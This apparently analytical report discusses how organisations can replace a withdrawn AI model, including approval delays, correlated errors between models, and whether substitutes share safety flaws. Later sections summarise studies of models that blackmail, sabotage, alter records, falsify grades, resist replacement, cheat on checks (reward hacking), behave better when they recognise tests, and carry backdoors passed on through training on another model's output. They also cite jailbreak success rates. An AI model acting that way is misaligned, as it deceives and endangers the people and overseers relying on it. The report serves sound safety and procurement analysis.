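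Michael gave the last detailed account of progress on 10 September, eight days after the first memo's 180-day period ended. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as estimating that about 90% had moved, with the rest due by the end of the month. He also said that all the work on Maven and other Palantir systems had moved "months ago". Michael had argued for the removal, so he had reason to describe it as a success. He didn't say whether the 90% referred to systems, users or requests. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have announced that it completed the removal, or how many exemptions it granted.

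Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the disruption either. In the spring, one official told Reuters that staff were doing some of Claude's work, such as searching large data sets, by hand in Excel. Developers complained about losing Claude Code and the agents they had made. An IT contractor said xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September, Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. These remarks may describe different model versions and different work, and none came with data.

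In Vincent's report, a US official who pays for Claude at home said that 20 minutes there could produce as much work as four hours on government systems. This is weak evidence about the models themselves, because the official blamed the military's GenAI.mil portal, which had no API, no way to build agents and no access to email. Claude would have had the same limits on that portal.

Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because it didn't depend on a single AI vendor for any of its work, according to O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*. The explanation is plausible, although a defence contractor would want to reassure its customers and shareholders. Michael admitted that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on one model.

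If Michael's account is roughly right, Hegseth's six months was slightly too short and Saunders's 12 to 18 months was much too long for most of the work. If "months ago" means at least two, Maven had moved within about four months of the March memo. Saunders was talking about replacing a whole system, but the Pentagon kept Maven and changed the model inside it, which may have needed a smaller review. The department's leaders also badly wanted the change to succeed. Saunders's estimate could still prove correct for some of the last 10%, which may well include the hardest systems. The outcome is compatible with the source's claim that installation is simple, but other steps took up the time.

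### One approval, from forecast to launch

ChatGPT's approval for unclassified military work has the clearest public dates. On 16 June, Konkel and Kelley reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (2026) that OpenAI expected to launch it on the GenAI.mil portal in early July. It arrived about eight weeks late, on 31 August, after months of security testing, as Tucker described it in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Grok joined the portal the same day, and Google's Gemini was already there, according to Vincent in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

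The process therefore took at least the eleven weeks between OpenAI's forecast and the launch, and probably much longer, even though the work was unclassified, the product was well known and the department was eager to have it. A planner who had relied on the supplier's date would have lacked the substitute for most of the summer.

### Getting the approval first

The loss formula from the first section shows the effect of such a delay in an emergency. As before, the invented values for a day's work are 100 with the old model, 90 with the substitute and 40 with no AI. Suppose the old model suddenly becomes unavailable for 180 days. If approving the substitute takes 120 days, the loss is 120 × 60 + 60 × 10 = 7,800. If the substitute is already approved and is running after two days, the loss is 2 × 60 + 178 × 10 = 1,900.

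Advance approval therefore saves 5,900 if the emergency happens. If the chance of that is 5% a year, keeping a second model approved is worth up to 295 a year, or about three days of the old model's work. This excludes the cost of switching models, which is about the same with or without advance approval.

The same reasoning applies in medicine and finance. A hospital may have to wait for a regulator to review a new version of a diagnostic product, or for its own safety committee to review a tool that sorts patients' messages. A bank that uses a model in lending decisions will normally want people who didn't build the system to validate it, and some financial rules also require plans for leaving a supplier. None of these reviewers can work much faster when a model becomes unavailable, and in a mass withdrawal they would receive many applications at once.

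American rules for medical devices already offer a partial solution. A manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration to authorise specified future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. It could try to include a named backup model in the plan, with the tests the model must pass before use. The agency might well refuse to treat a different developer's model as a planned change, but it would be better to learn that before an emergency.

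Officials could instead waive the approval in an emergency. That may be acceptable for low-risk work or where a person checks every answer, and it would be sensible to decide in advance which uses qualify. For riskier uses, a waiver means either running an unreviewed model or keeping the one that caused the emergency.

Approvals also go out of date. At the pace of releases in 2026, a substitute that took four months to approve could easily be a generation old before anyone used it. The appeals court made a similar point about Claude when it said the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". That is probably true for everyday work, but a reserve needed for a few weeks or months can be somewhat old, provided the host still serves the approved version. With an open-weight model, the organisation can keep the exact file the reviewers tested.

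## Checking whether the substitute makes the same mistakes

Reviewers deciding whether to approve a substitute normally look at its overall error rate, which doesn't show whether it makes mistakes on the same cases as the model it replaces. If a hospital stops using a model because its summaries keep leaving out patients' kidney disease, a substitute with the same overall error rate might leave it out just as often, or far less often. Misconduct and safeguard failures need different tests from these ordinary errors of fact and judgement.

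### Three ways to measure overlap

Let A be the withdrawn model and B the substitute.

- The joint error rate is the chance that both models err on a case.
- The repeat rate is the chance that B errs on a case where A erred. It equals the joint error rate divided by A's error rate.
- The same-answer rate is the chance that the two models give the same wrong answer when both err.

Suppose that each model errs on 100 cases out of 1,000.

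| | Both right | Only A wrong | Only B wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 810 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| B errs on half of A's failures | 850 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The joint error rate is 1% in the first row and 5% in the second, and the repeat rate is 10% and 50%.

The repeat rate matters most for substitution because it gives the share of A's mistakes that B will also make. The joint error rate is useful when both models are running and only one has to be right, but after a withdrawal only B is left. The same-answer rate matters if the customer uses B to check A's earlier work, because B is unlikely to flag an answer it would have given itself.

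An advantage of a high repeat rate is that B makes fewer new mistakes, 50 in the second row compared with 90 in the first. A customer that lost A for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, such as a legal order, might prefer mistakes that its staff already know how to catch, but a customer that gave up A because of its mistakes needs a low repeat rate.

Many studies report the correlation between two models' errors instead of the repeat rate. If both models have error rate q and the correlation is r, the repeat rate is q + r(1 − q), so the second row corresponds to a correlation of 0.44.

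### The evidence from leaderboards

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), examined more than 350 models using a résumé-screening task and two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Hugging Face, a site where developers publish open-weight models, runs one leaderboard, and Stanford University runs the other, HELM.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both wrong | Expected by chance |
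|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

A HELM question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. Most Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options, so chance matches are rarer. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM matched more often than chance. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this random-choice baseline is somewhat too low, because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

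The 60% is how often the two models give the same answer when both are wrong. It would be the same whether they were both wrong on 1% of questions or on 5%, so a customer can't tell from it how many of A's mistakes B will repeat.

In the third task, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and Kim and colleagues compared 450 of those ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors correlated at about 0.65. Part of that correlation may come from the human ratings, since one odd rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction. Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About a fifth of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if each employer had independently picked applicants at random. Some of those applicants may have been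 unsuitable, but an employer that switched models would probably go on rejecting many of the same people.

More accurate models had more correlated errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for developer and, where they knew it, architecture. On HELM, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 points more agreement on wrong answers, while sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added 6.6 points and sharing an architecture added 7.6. Switching to another company's model therefore helps, but less than a customer might hope. The most accurate substitutes are still usually the best choice because they make fewer mistakes overall.

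Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure called CAPA, which uses the probability that each model gives to every option:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the probability that the two models would agree if each picked an option according to its own probabilities, averaged over all the questions. c_exp is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies as these two. For questions with k options, it is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(k − 1), where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities the models give to the right answer. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent ones would, and the maximum is 1.

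Take the second row of the earlier table, with four options per question, and suppose the models give the same wrong answer on 30 of their 50 joint errors. If each model assigns probability 1 to the answer it chooses, they agree on 880 of 1,000 cases. Chance agreement is 0.813, so κ is (0.88 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.36.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. On both tests, κ was higher among the more accurate models. Their study and Kim's date from 2025, so neither covers the models customers would choose now.

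### Why models err together

Two unrelated models would both tend to fail on hard cases. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the same leaderboard data, adjusting for each question's difficulty. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. The result is more convincing because Garg also worked on Kim's study.

It doesn't settle the matter, however, because Jo and colleagues had to infer difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same weakness, the questions that expose it will just look hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlations nearly vanished, then reappeared as other developers' models were added. The Hugging Face models also formed two clusters that seemed to follow who had made them rather than which subjects they were good at, which is better evidence of a common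 origin.

A customer can measure the repeat rate without resolving this dispute, but the cause affects what to do next. If a case is hard for every model, switching again won't help. If the mistake comes from training that only some models share, a model trained differently may avoid it.

Researchers have proposed several causes besides difficulty, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Shared data is one reason different models can make the same mistakes. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) found that, when asked for product recommendations, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models differed in which brands they recommended but left out the same little-known ones. The shared omissions are consistent with training on the same websites, although some of the overlap could come from web searches.

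Similar methods may also lead models to make the same mistakes. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger in models with extra training to follow instructions. Using Mamba, an alternative to the usual architecture, didn't appear to be enough to make errors more varied. Both findings suggest that training matters more than architecture, but Kim's regression found that architecture also had an effect.

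Developers also train models on other models' outputs, which could pass mistakes from one company to another. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Some undisclosed connection seems likely, but it could be a shared base model rather than training on outputs. None of these studies separates the effect of training on outputs from that of shared training data, and doing so would probably require the developers' training records.

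Faulty test questions can make independent mistakes look correlated. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 20 of 1,000 four-option questions, both models answer those 20 correctly, and their real mistakes are independent. If each model is marked wrong 100 times, the repeat rate will appear to be about 27%, when it is really 8%, and the same-answer rate will appear to be 84%.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models got wrong, sometimes with the same answer. Some of those questions might have wrong answers in the answer key. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested whether wrong reference answers explained the shared errors on rough numerical estimates, where different models' errors correlated at 0.59. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them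 changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%, so wrong reference answers were not the main cause of the shared errors in that study.

### From multiple choice to real work

These correlations might not carry over to most jobs, which rarely consist of choosing from a list. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave a set of models the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without answer options. With the options, every question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without them, all the models failed on the same ten questions (12.7%). A model that doesn't know an answer can sometimes guess it from the options, so multiple-choice tests can understate how often every model in a group fails on the same question.

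Chen also measured newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mixture of mostly easy tests, errors correlated at 0.53 within a developer's family and 0.46 between families. If two models each erred 10% of the time, one would repeat about 58% of the other's errors at the within-family correlation and about 51% at the between-family correlation.

Forecasting errors overlap even more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the human figures come from different questions and a surprising event can make every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

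In 1986, Knight and Leveson asked programmers to write the same program separately and found that many of the programs failed on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They ran 48 programs on a million inputs, and at least two programs failed on 429 of them, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many agents made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Even so, taking the majority answer of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

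*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 mostly older models on 224 programming problems. Programs from different models failed together less often than programs from the same model, but still far more often than they would by chance. Unusual inputs increased the overlap.

Results for current agents on longer tasks are just starting to appear. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to an hour to find and repair security flaws in real software, with four attempts at each of 250 tasks. *RobotWorld* (2026) tested models on 84 tasks that involved operating robots. Both papers include enough detail to calculate repeat rates.

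| Test | Model A, and tasks it failed | Model B, and how many of those it also failed | Repeat rate | B's failure rate on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-bench | GPT-6 Astra, 68 | Claude Opus 5.5, 35 | 51% | 21% |
| CWE-bench | Claude Opus 5.5, 52 | GPT-6 Astra, 35 | 67% | 27% |
| RobotWorld | Astra, 68 | Claude Opus 5.5, 63 | 93% | 85% |

On CWE-bench, a task counts as failed only if all four attempts failed. Astra failed 68 of the 250 tasks and Opus failed 52. To estimate how many failures the models would share by chance, Nogueira and colleagues multiply the two failure counts and divide by the number of tasks, which gives about 14. The models actually shared 35. Replacing Astra with Opus would therefore have fixed about half of Astra's failures, while replacing Opus with Astra would have fixed only about a third of Opus's. Some failures may not be mistakes, since the benchmark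 also counts refusals by safety filters as failures.

The RobotWorld repeat rate looks much worse, but Opus failed most of the tasks anyway. A repeat rate is not very informative unless it is compared with B's ordinary failure rate.

Trying more models eventually stops helping because they all fail some of the same tasks. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), Astra failed 31 of 157 planning tasks. Nine other models together solved 16 of those, but none solved the remaining 15. The share of tasks that no model solves is larger on harder tests. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), all the models failed the same 38 of the 69 long programming tasks, and in *LiveUIBench* (2026), most of the 500 app tasks were solved by none of the 17 models.

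These figures show that agents fail on the same tasks, but not whether they make the same mistakes. Two agents can fail a 20-step job at different steps and for different reasons. The same-answer rate has no obvious equivalent here unless someone reads the records and compares where each agent went wrong.

### Replaying recorded failures

A particular customer gets the best evidence by giving B the cases that A got wrong. For each case, the customer needs a correct answer confirmed by a person and the full input, including any documents and tool results that A received. It also needs a random sample of cases that A got right, because testing only A's failures would miss any new mistakes B makes.

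People, rather than models, should grade the answers wherever possible. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one, so it misses the mistakes this test is meant to find. Goel and colleagues found that model judges also give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy.

The customer should run each case several times, because a model can fail a task on one attempt and complete it on another. Gemini 4 Argon completed 19 of the 69 tasks in *Multi-step SWE* at least once in four attempts, but only about a tenth of its attempts succeeded. A log of single failures will therefore include some cases that A failed by chance. If A would repeat only 60% of its recorded failures on a second try, then a B that repeats 50% of them is only a small improvement. The customer can measure A's repeat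 rate only while A is still available, so it should rerun A's failures as it collects them.

Suppose that B fails on 50 of 100 recorded failures and on 5.6% of the cases A got right. If A erred on 10% of all cases, B's overall error rate is

0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.056 ≈ 10%

Pooling equal numbers of both kinds of case would give 28%, which is too high because A's failures are much rarer in real work than in the test. With 100 failures, the 95% confidence interval for the repeat rate runs from about 40% to 60%. With 20 failures and 10 repeats, it would run from 30% to 70%, which is too wide to choose between most substitutes.

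The records may be biased, because they contain only mistakes that somebody noticed. If the customer had been using B to check A's work, the records will mostly contain errors that B can spot, so B's repeat rate will look too low. Having people check a random sample of A's old answers would correct for this.

A customer with few recorded failures can shortlist substitutes with an indirect test that compares how the models write. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared the writing of 38 models by measuring how much space a compression program saved when it compressed two models' replies together. On ten separate benchmarks, the pairs with the most different writing had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. The relationship was weak, with an average rank correlation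 of −0.22 after allowing for ability and similarity of meaning, so comparing writing can't replace a test on real failures.

The replay also shows where the work itself needs to change. Ron and colleagues traced some shared failures to a specification that was unclear about how to measure an angle. Clearer instructions might have prevented those failures in every model. If B repeats a serious mistake after the customer has clarified the instructions, and no other candidate avoids it, a person should handle such cases.

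## Checking whether the substitute has the same safety flaw

Replaying recorded failures works for mistakes that a customer has noticed. But a safety flaw serious enough to take a model out of service may never have shown up in that customer's work, so the customer has to rely largely on other people's tests.

### What Anthropic found after the Fable 5 order

After the June order, Anthropic checked whether other models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the year before.

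Opus 4.8, which took over most of the displaced work in Hua's data, was no safer in this respect than the model it replaced. It may have been slightly worse, since Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) notes that other public models found the vulnerabilities without anyone having to bypass their safeguards. This also means that the withdrawal removed very little danger. An attacker who loses access to a model loses only its advantage over the best one still available, and for this task there was hardly any.

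Anthropic was a party to the dispute and wanted the order lifted. It chose the tests and didn't say how many attempts or how much guidance each model needed. A weaker model that can repeat a particular finding may still be much worse at making new ones. The tests covered only what was in Amazon's report, and a broader bypass might have unlocked the hacking ability that Fable 5 shared with Mythos 5. The order was too vague for outsiders to tell whether officials were worried about something broader.

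### Four kinds of flaw

The Fable 5 case involved both a safeguard that failed and a capability that turned out to be ordinary. Separating the two helps because they spread between models in different ways. A model may also have learned harmful conduct that nobody asked for, such as cheating or deceiving its users, or somebody may have tampered with its training data or weights.

| Flaw | Does an older version share it? | Does a rival's model? | Does an open-weight model? |
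|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Less likely the further back it goes | Likely, if it is about as capable | Perhaps not yet, but probably within months |
| Failed safeguard | Often, and its protections may be weaker | Possibly | Users can remove the safeguards anyway |
| Harmful conduct learned in training | Likely, if the same training produced it | Varies enormously | Varies enormously |
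| Tampering | No, if it predates the tampering | Unlikely, unless it used the same data | Unlikely, unless it descends from the same weights or data |

Dangerous capabilities mostly increase with general ability, so an older version is the natural choice. Open-weight models are months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, so withdrawing a closed model for its hacking ability probably delays wider access to that ability by less than a year. The safer substitute will also be worse at legitimate work that needs the same ability. For example, a model that couldn't find vulnerabilities would have been no use to Mythos 5's partners.

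### Safeguards

A method of bypassing one developer's safeguards sometimes works on another developer's model too. Customers normally don't know the method and shouldn't learn it, so the withdrawn model's developer or a government testing body should test it on the likely substitutes and tell customers the results.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a security company, shows how much protection varies between developers. In its tests of requests for help with chemical weapons, a single attempt broke the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time and those of Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% of the time. This fourfold difference matters a good deal against casual misuse but less against persistent attackers. If each attempt were independent and succeeded with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 50 attempts,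 that is 51% with Astra and 95% with Neon. Independence is a crude assumption, but *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan found that safeguards weakened under sustained pressure. The substitute's operator therefore has to watch for repeated attempts and block the accounts making them.

Good protection against one kind of attack doesn't imply good protection against another. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting malicious instructions hidden in documents and web pages, but they did worse than OpenAI's at refusing dangerous requests. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL followed hidden instructions 94.3% of the time when attackers had 15 attempts. A company replacing a customer-service agent probably cares more about hidden instructions than about requests for help with chemical weapons, so it would rank the candidates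 differently.

Anthropic argued on the day of the order that no developer can currently make a model immune to bypasses, and that withdrawing models over narrow ones would halt new releases across the industry. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but if no model is immune, the mere existence of a bypass can't help a government choose a substitute. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score close to zero on added ability. A government that used these criteria would have to test the substitutes before ordering a withdrawal, because the score for added ability depends on what other models can do.

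### Misconduct that many models share

In June 2025 Anthropic published a test of 16 leading models from several developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. The models worked as agents in invented companies, with access to email, and faced a threat to their goals or their continued existence. Fortune (2025) notes that the experiments deliberately left them few options. Models from every major provider sometimes engaged in misconduct such as blackmail or leaking secrets, and VentureBeat reports blackmail rates of up to 96%. In the most extreme scenario, where an agent could let an executive die to avoid its own replacement, Lawfare reports that only Claude Sonnet 3.7 always accepted being replaced.

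A customer choosing a substitute needs to know whether such differences are large and stable enough to rely on. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, the follow-up study by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), covered newer models from six developers and measured several kinds of misconduct separately. In one scenario, a research agent objected to an experiment and could secretly sabotage it. In another, a company founder asked an agent to help hide a suspicious payment, and the researchers counted how often it altered company records. In a third, a model had to grade another model's refusal to follow instructions, knowing that an honest grade would train future models to refuse less.

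| Model | Secret sabotage | Altered records | Knowingly or otherwise gave the wrong grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 12% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 14% |

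Suppose a company withdrew Opus 4.8 because it falsified grades. Going back to Opus 4.7 or 4.6 wouldn't help, but moving to GPT-5.5 apparently would. However, GPT-5.5 altered records for a dishonest founder in 13 runs out of 20, while Opus 4.8 did so once. A company that tested the substitute only for falsifying grades could easily accept a model with a worse flaw.

The table is poor evidence for ranking developers, as Lynch and colleagues warn. They developed the scenarios by searching for failures in particular models, and all the grading cases involved refusals by a Claude model on subjects Claude models tend to treat as morally important. Other models might falsify grades about something else. Each model also had only 20 runs, and by the study's error-bar method, a model that never misbehaved in 20 runs could still misbehave about 16% of the time. The grading result is the most convincing,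 because reversing the stated consequence of the grade cut Opus 4.8's wrong answers from 74% to 3% while the cases stayed the same.

Given that result, a customer who uses a language model to grade a substitute shouldn't tell the grader that a bad grade will get the substitute rejected or retrained.

### How much cheating rates differ

Gray Swan tests 20 models in 25 scenarios for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to satisfy an automatic check without properly doing the task. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. In the December 2026 results that Faisal reports, how often agents cheated ranged from almost never to most of the time.

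| Model or group | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

On these figures, rolling back from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5 would more than triple the cheating rate. If Google had to withdraw every Gemini 4 model because of cheating, many developers would fall back on Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated more than any other model in the test. AI companies have evidently been training this behaviour out of their newer models, so when cheating is the problem, a rival's current model is probably a much better substitute than an older version.

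Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private tests to AI developers. Its estimates are imprecise (the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), but not enough to explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes harder tests in which models had to break into simulated computer systems while obeying rules about what they could attack. Every model tried to cheat in some runs. The rates in The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* include 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4, each from 475 runs, so switching between those two developers would have made only a modest difference. AISI found no clear relationship between cheating and ability, and concluded that the details of training matter a lot. Asking a candidate model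 whether it cheated is unreliable, because models often failed to acknowledge cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

A low rate may also mean that the model recognised the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick, tentative experiment in which one line was added to a task, stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single task on which Fable 5.2 was already known to cheat, so 34% isn't its usual rate. Still, a customer comparing a substitute with the withdrawn model should use tasks that resemble the customer's own work, leave out any mention of testing, and have someone read what the agents did.

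### Catching the flaw from old work

A substitute that has never cheated may start doing so after it replaces a model that did. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record contained a cheat that had been accepted, 94% of agents cheated too, including agents that rarely did so alone. Most agents still copied the cheat when it was labelled as rejected.

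The cheating also carried over to new problems. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and were then given a different problem with an empty record cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen only an empty record.

This complicates the earlier advice to give a weaker substitute the full history of an unfinished task. If the old model was withdrawn for cheating, the customer should delete its suspect work from the history rather than mark it as wrong, and should start the substitute in a fresh session. The customer should also delete any examples of good work in the instructions that the old model produced.

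### Versions built from the same base

Developers usually make several versions from one base model, the network produced by the first and largest stage of training, so a flaw in the base model can appear in all of them. Flaws can also spread from one version to another, because developers train models partly on other models' output.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues demonstrated a form of this that they called subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student also came to prefer owls, but only if both models came from the same base model.

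A simplified version of the theory explains why a shared base matters. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and the teacher's extra training shifts its weights by a small amount d. On some unrelated input, this changes its outputs by about Jd, where J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. A small training step that pulls the student's outputs towards the teacher's then shifts the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is the size of the step. To see whether the two shifts point the same way, multiply them:

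d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|² ≥ 0

The student can't move away from the teacher, and if the outputs changed at all, it moves partly towards the teacher, whatever the input is about. The result doesn't hold for a student that started from different weights, because its J is different.

Later experiments extended the finding to more worrying traits. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a student on numbers from a teacher they had steered into cheating at computer chess. The student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% before training. Numbers from teachers without the cheating tendency didn't raise the rate.

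It is uncertain how often this happens in practice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect disappeared when all of a student's weights were retrained instead of a small add-on, and that it usually faded if the student's instructions differed between training and use. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reported the effect with full retraining, though in a very small model. It also found weak transfer between unrelated models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any comparison student, and the typical increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the architectures differed, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points.

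The order in which versions were trained matters as much as whether they share a base. If version 2 of a model is flawed and the developer trained version 3 on its output, version 3 is suspect even if the developer carefully filtered that output. Version 1 can't have picked up the flaw this way, but it may still have it if the flaw was already in the base or if all three versions learned from the same tasks. Those simpler routes are probably more common than subliminal learning. Customers can't tell any of this from a product name, so the developer has to disclose which versions share a base and which were trained on another version's output. Customers need the same information about open-weight models, because many are modified copies of other companies' models.

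### Tampering

Tampering can leave a backdoor, meaning harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student model trained only on numbers the teacher generated then answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and on none with a man's name. A backdoor in one version could therefore spread, in a weakened form, to versions trained on its output.

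Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a flaw that appears only in response to a rare trigger. If the trigger occurs in one request in 10,000 and the model then misbehaves 23.5% of the time, a test of 3,000 randomly chosen requests has only about a 7% chance of showing any misbehaviour. Records of who could change the weights and data, and when, are better evidence. If they show that an attacker got in during March, a copy saved in February is a good substitute, provided nobody has changed it since. A rival's model should be fine unless the attacker planted poisoned text on public websites, where every developer might have collected it.

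### When every frontier developer's model has the flaw

The hardest case is a flaw that comes from a training method all the leading developers use. Reward hacking, which arises in reinforcement learning, is the obvious candidate. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader, often an automatic program, rewards success. If the grader is easy to fool, the training rewards the model for fooling it.

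The problem has appeared at several companies. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that all but one of 22 frontier models cheated on a cybersecurity benchmark. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) collects incidents involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer of Qwen. In August, Stokel-Walker reported that Anthropic and OpenAI agents had taken unauthorised actions online during British safety tests (*Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*). *Anthropic has some alignment problems* reports that Anthropic paused its riskiest reinforcement learning that summer because of what the training data was teaching its models.

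If cheating caused a serious accident and a government decided to act against the whole class of models, the models still available would depend on how it defined the class.

It could ban every model trained with the method. That would remove the current models of every major developer, including the open-weight ones, and leave mostly models from 2025 or earlier. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI didn't sell as a reasoning model, probably had less of this training, though only OpenAI knows how much. It wasn't far behind GPT-5.4 on the business-school cases, so a lot of drafting and analysis could continue, but long programming jobs and other unattended work would mostly have to stop. Once OpenAI retires GPT-4.1 from its API in January, it would have to restore the model before anyone could use it as a fallback. Older open-weight models are a better basis for such a plan because they have no retirement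 date.

A limit on measured cheating would sacrifice far less ability. If the limit were 5%, at least six of Gray Swan's 20 models would pass, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, two of the most capable models on sale. No open-weight model in the test would pass. But the government would be relying heavily on the tests. Opus 5.5's confidence interval extends well above 5%, and Fable 5.2's behaviour in peralice's experiment suggests that its low score might partly reflect an ability to recognise tests.

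It could also leave the models in service but stop them from acting unsupervised. A model that only drafts text for a person can't delete another team's files, but it can still give a misleading answer, so this restriction works best where the person can check the result.

With the first section's invented figures, if the only permitted substitute were worth 60 a day instead of 90, a 30-day withdrawal would cost 1,240 instead of 400, about three times as much. The embedding argument is much more persuasive here than when only one model is withdrawn, because the good substitutes are unavailable too.

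Some uses would be affected much more than others. The hypothetical hospital could keep drafting discharge letters with an older model, and doctors would notice little difference. But its drug-ordering agent and the wholesaler's would both have to stop, and pharmacists would go back to ordering by phone.

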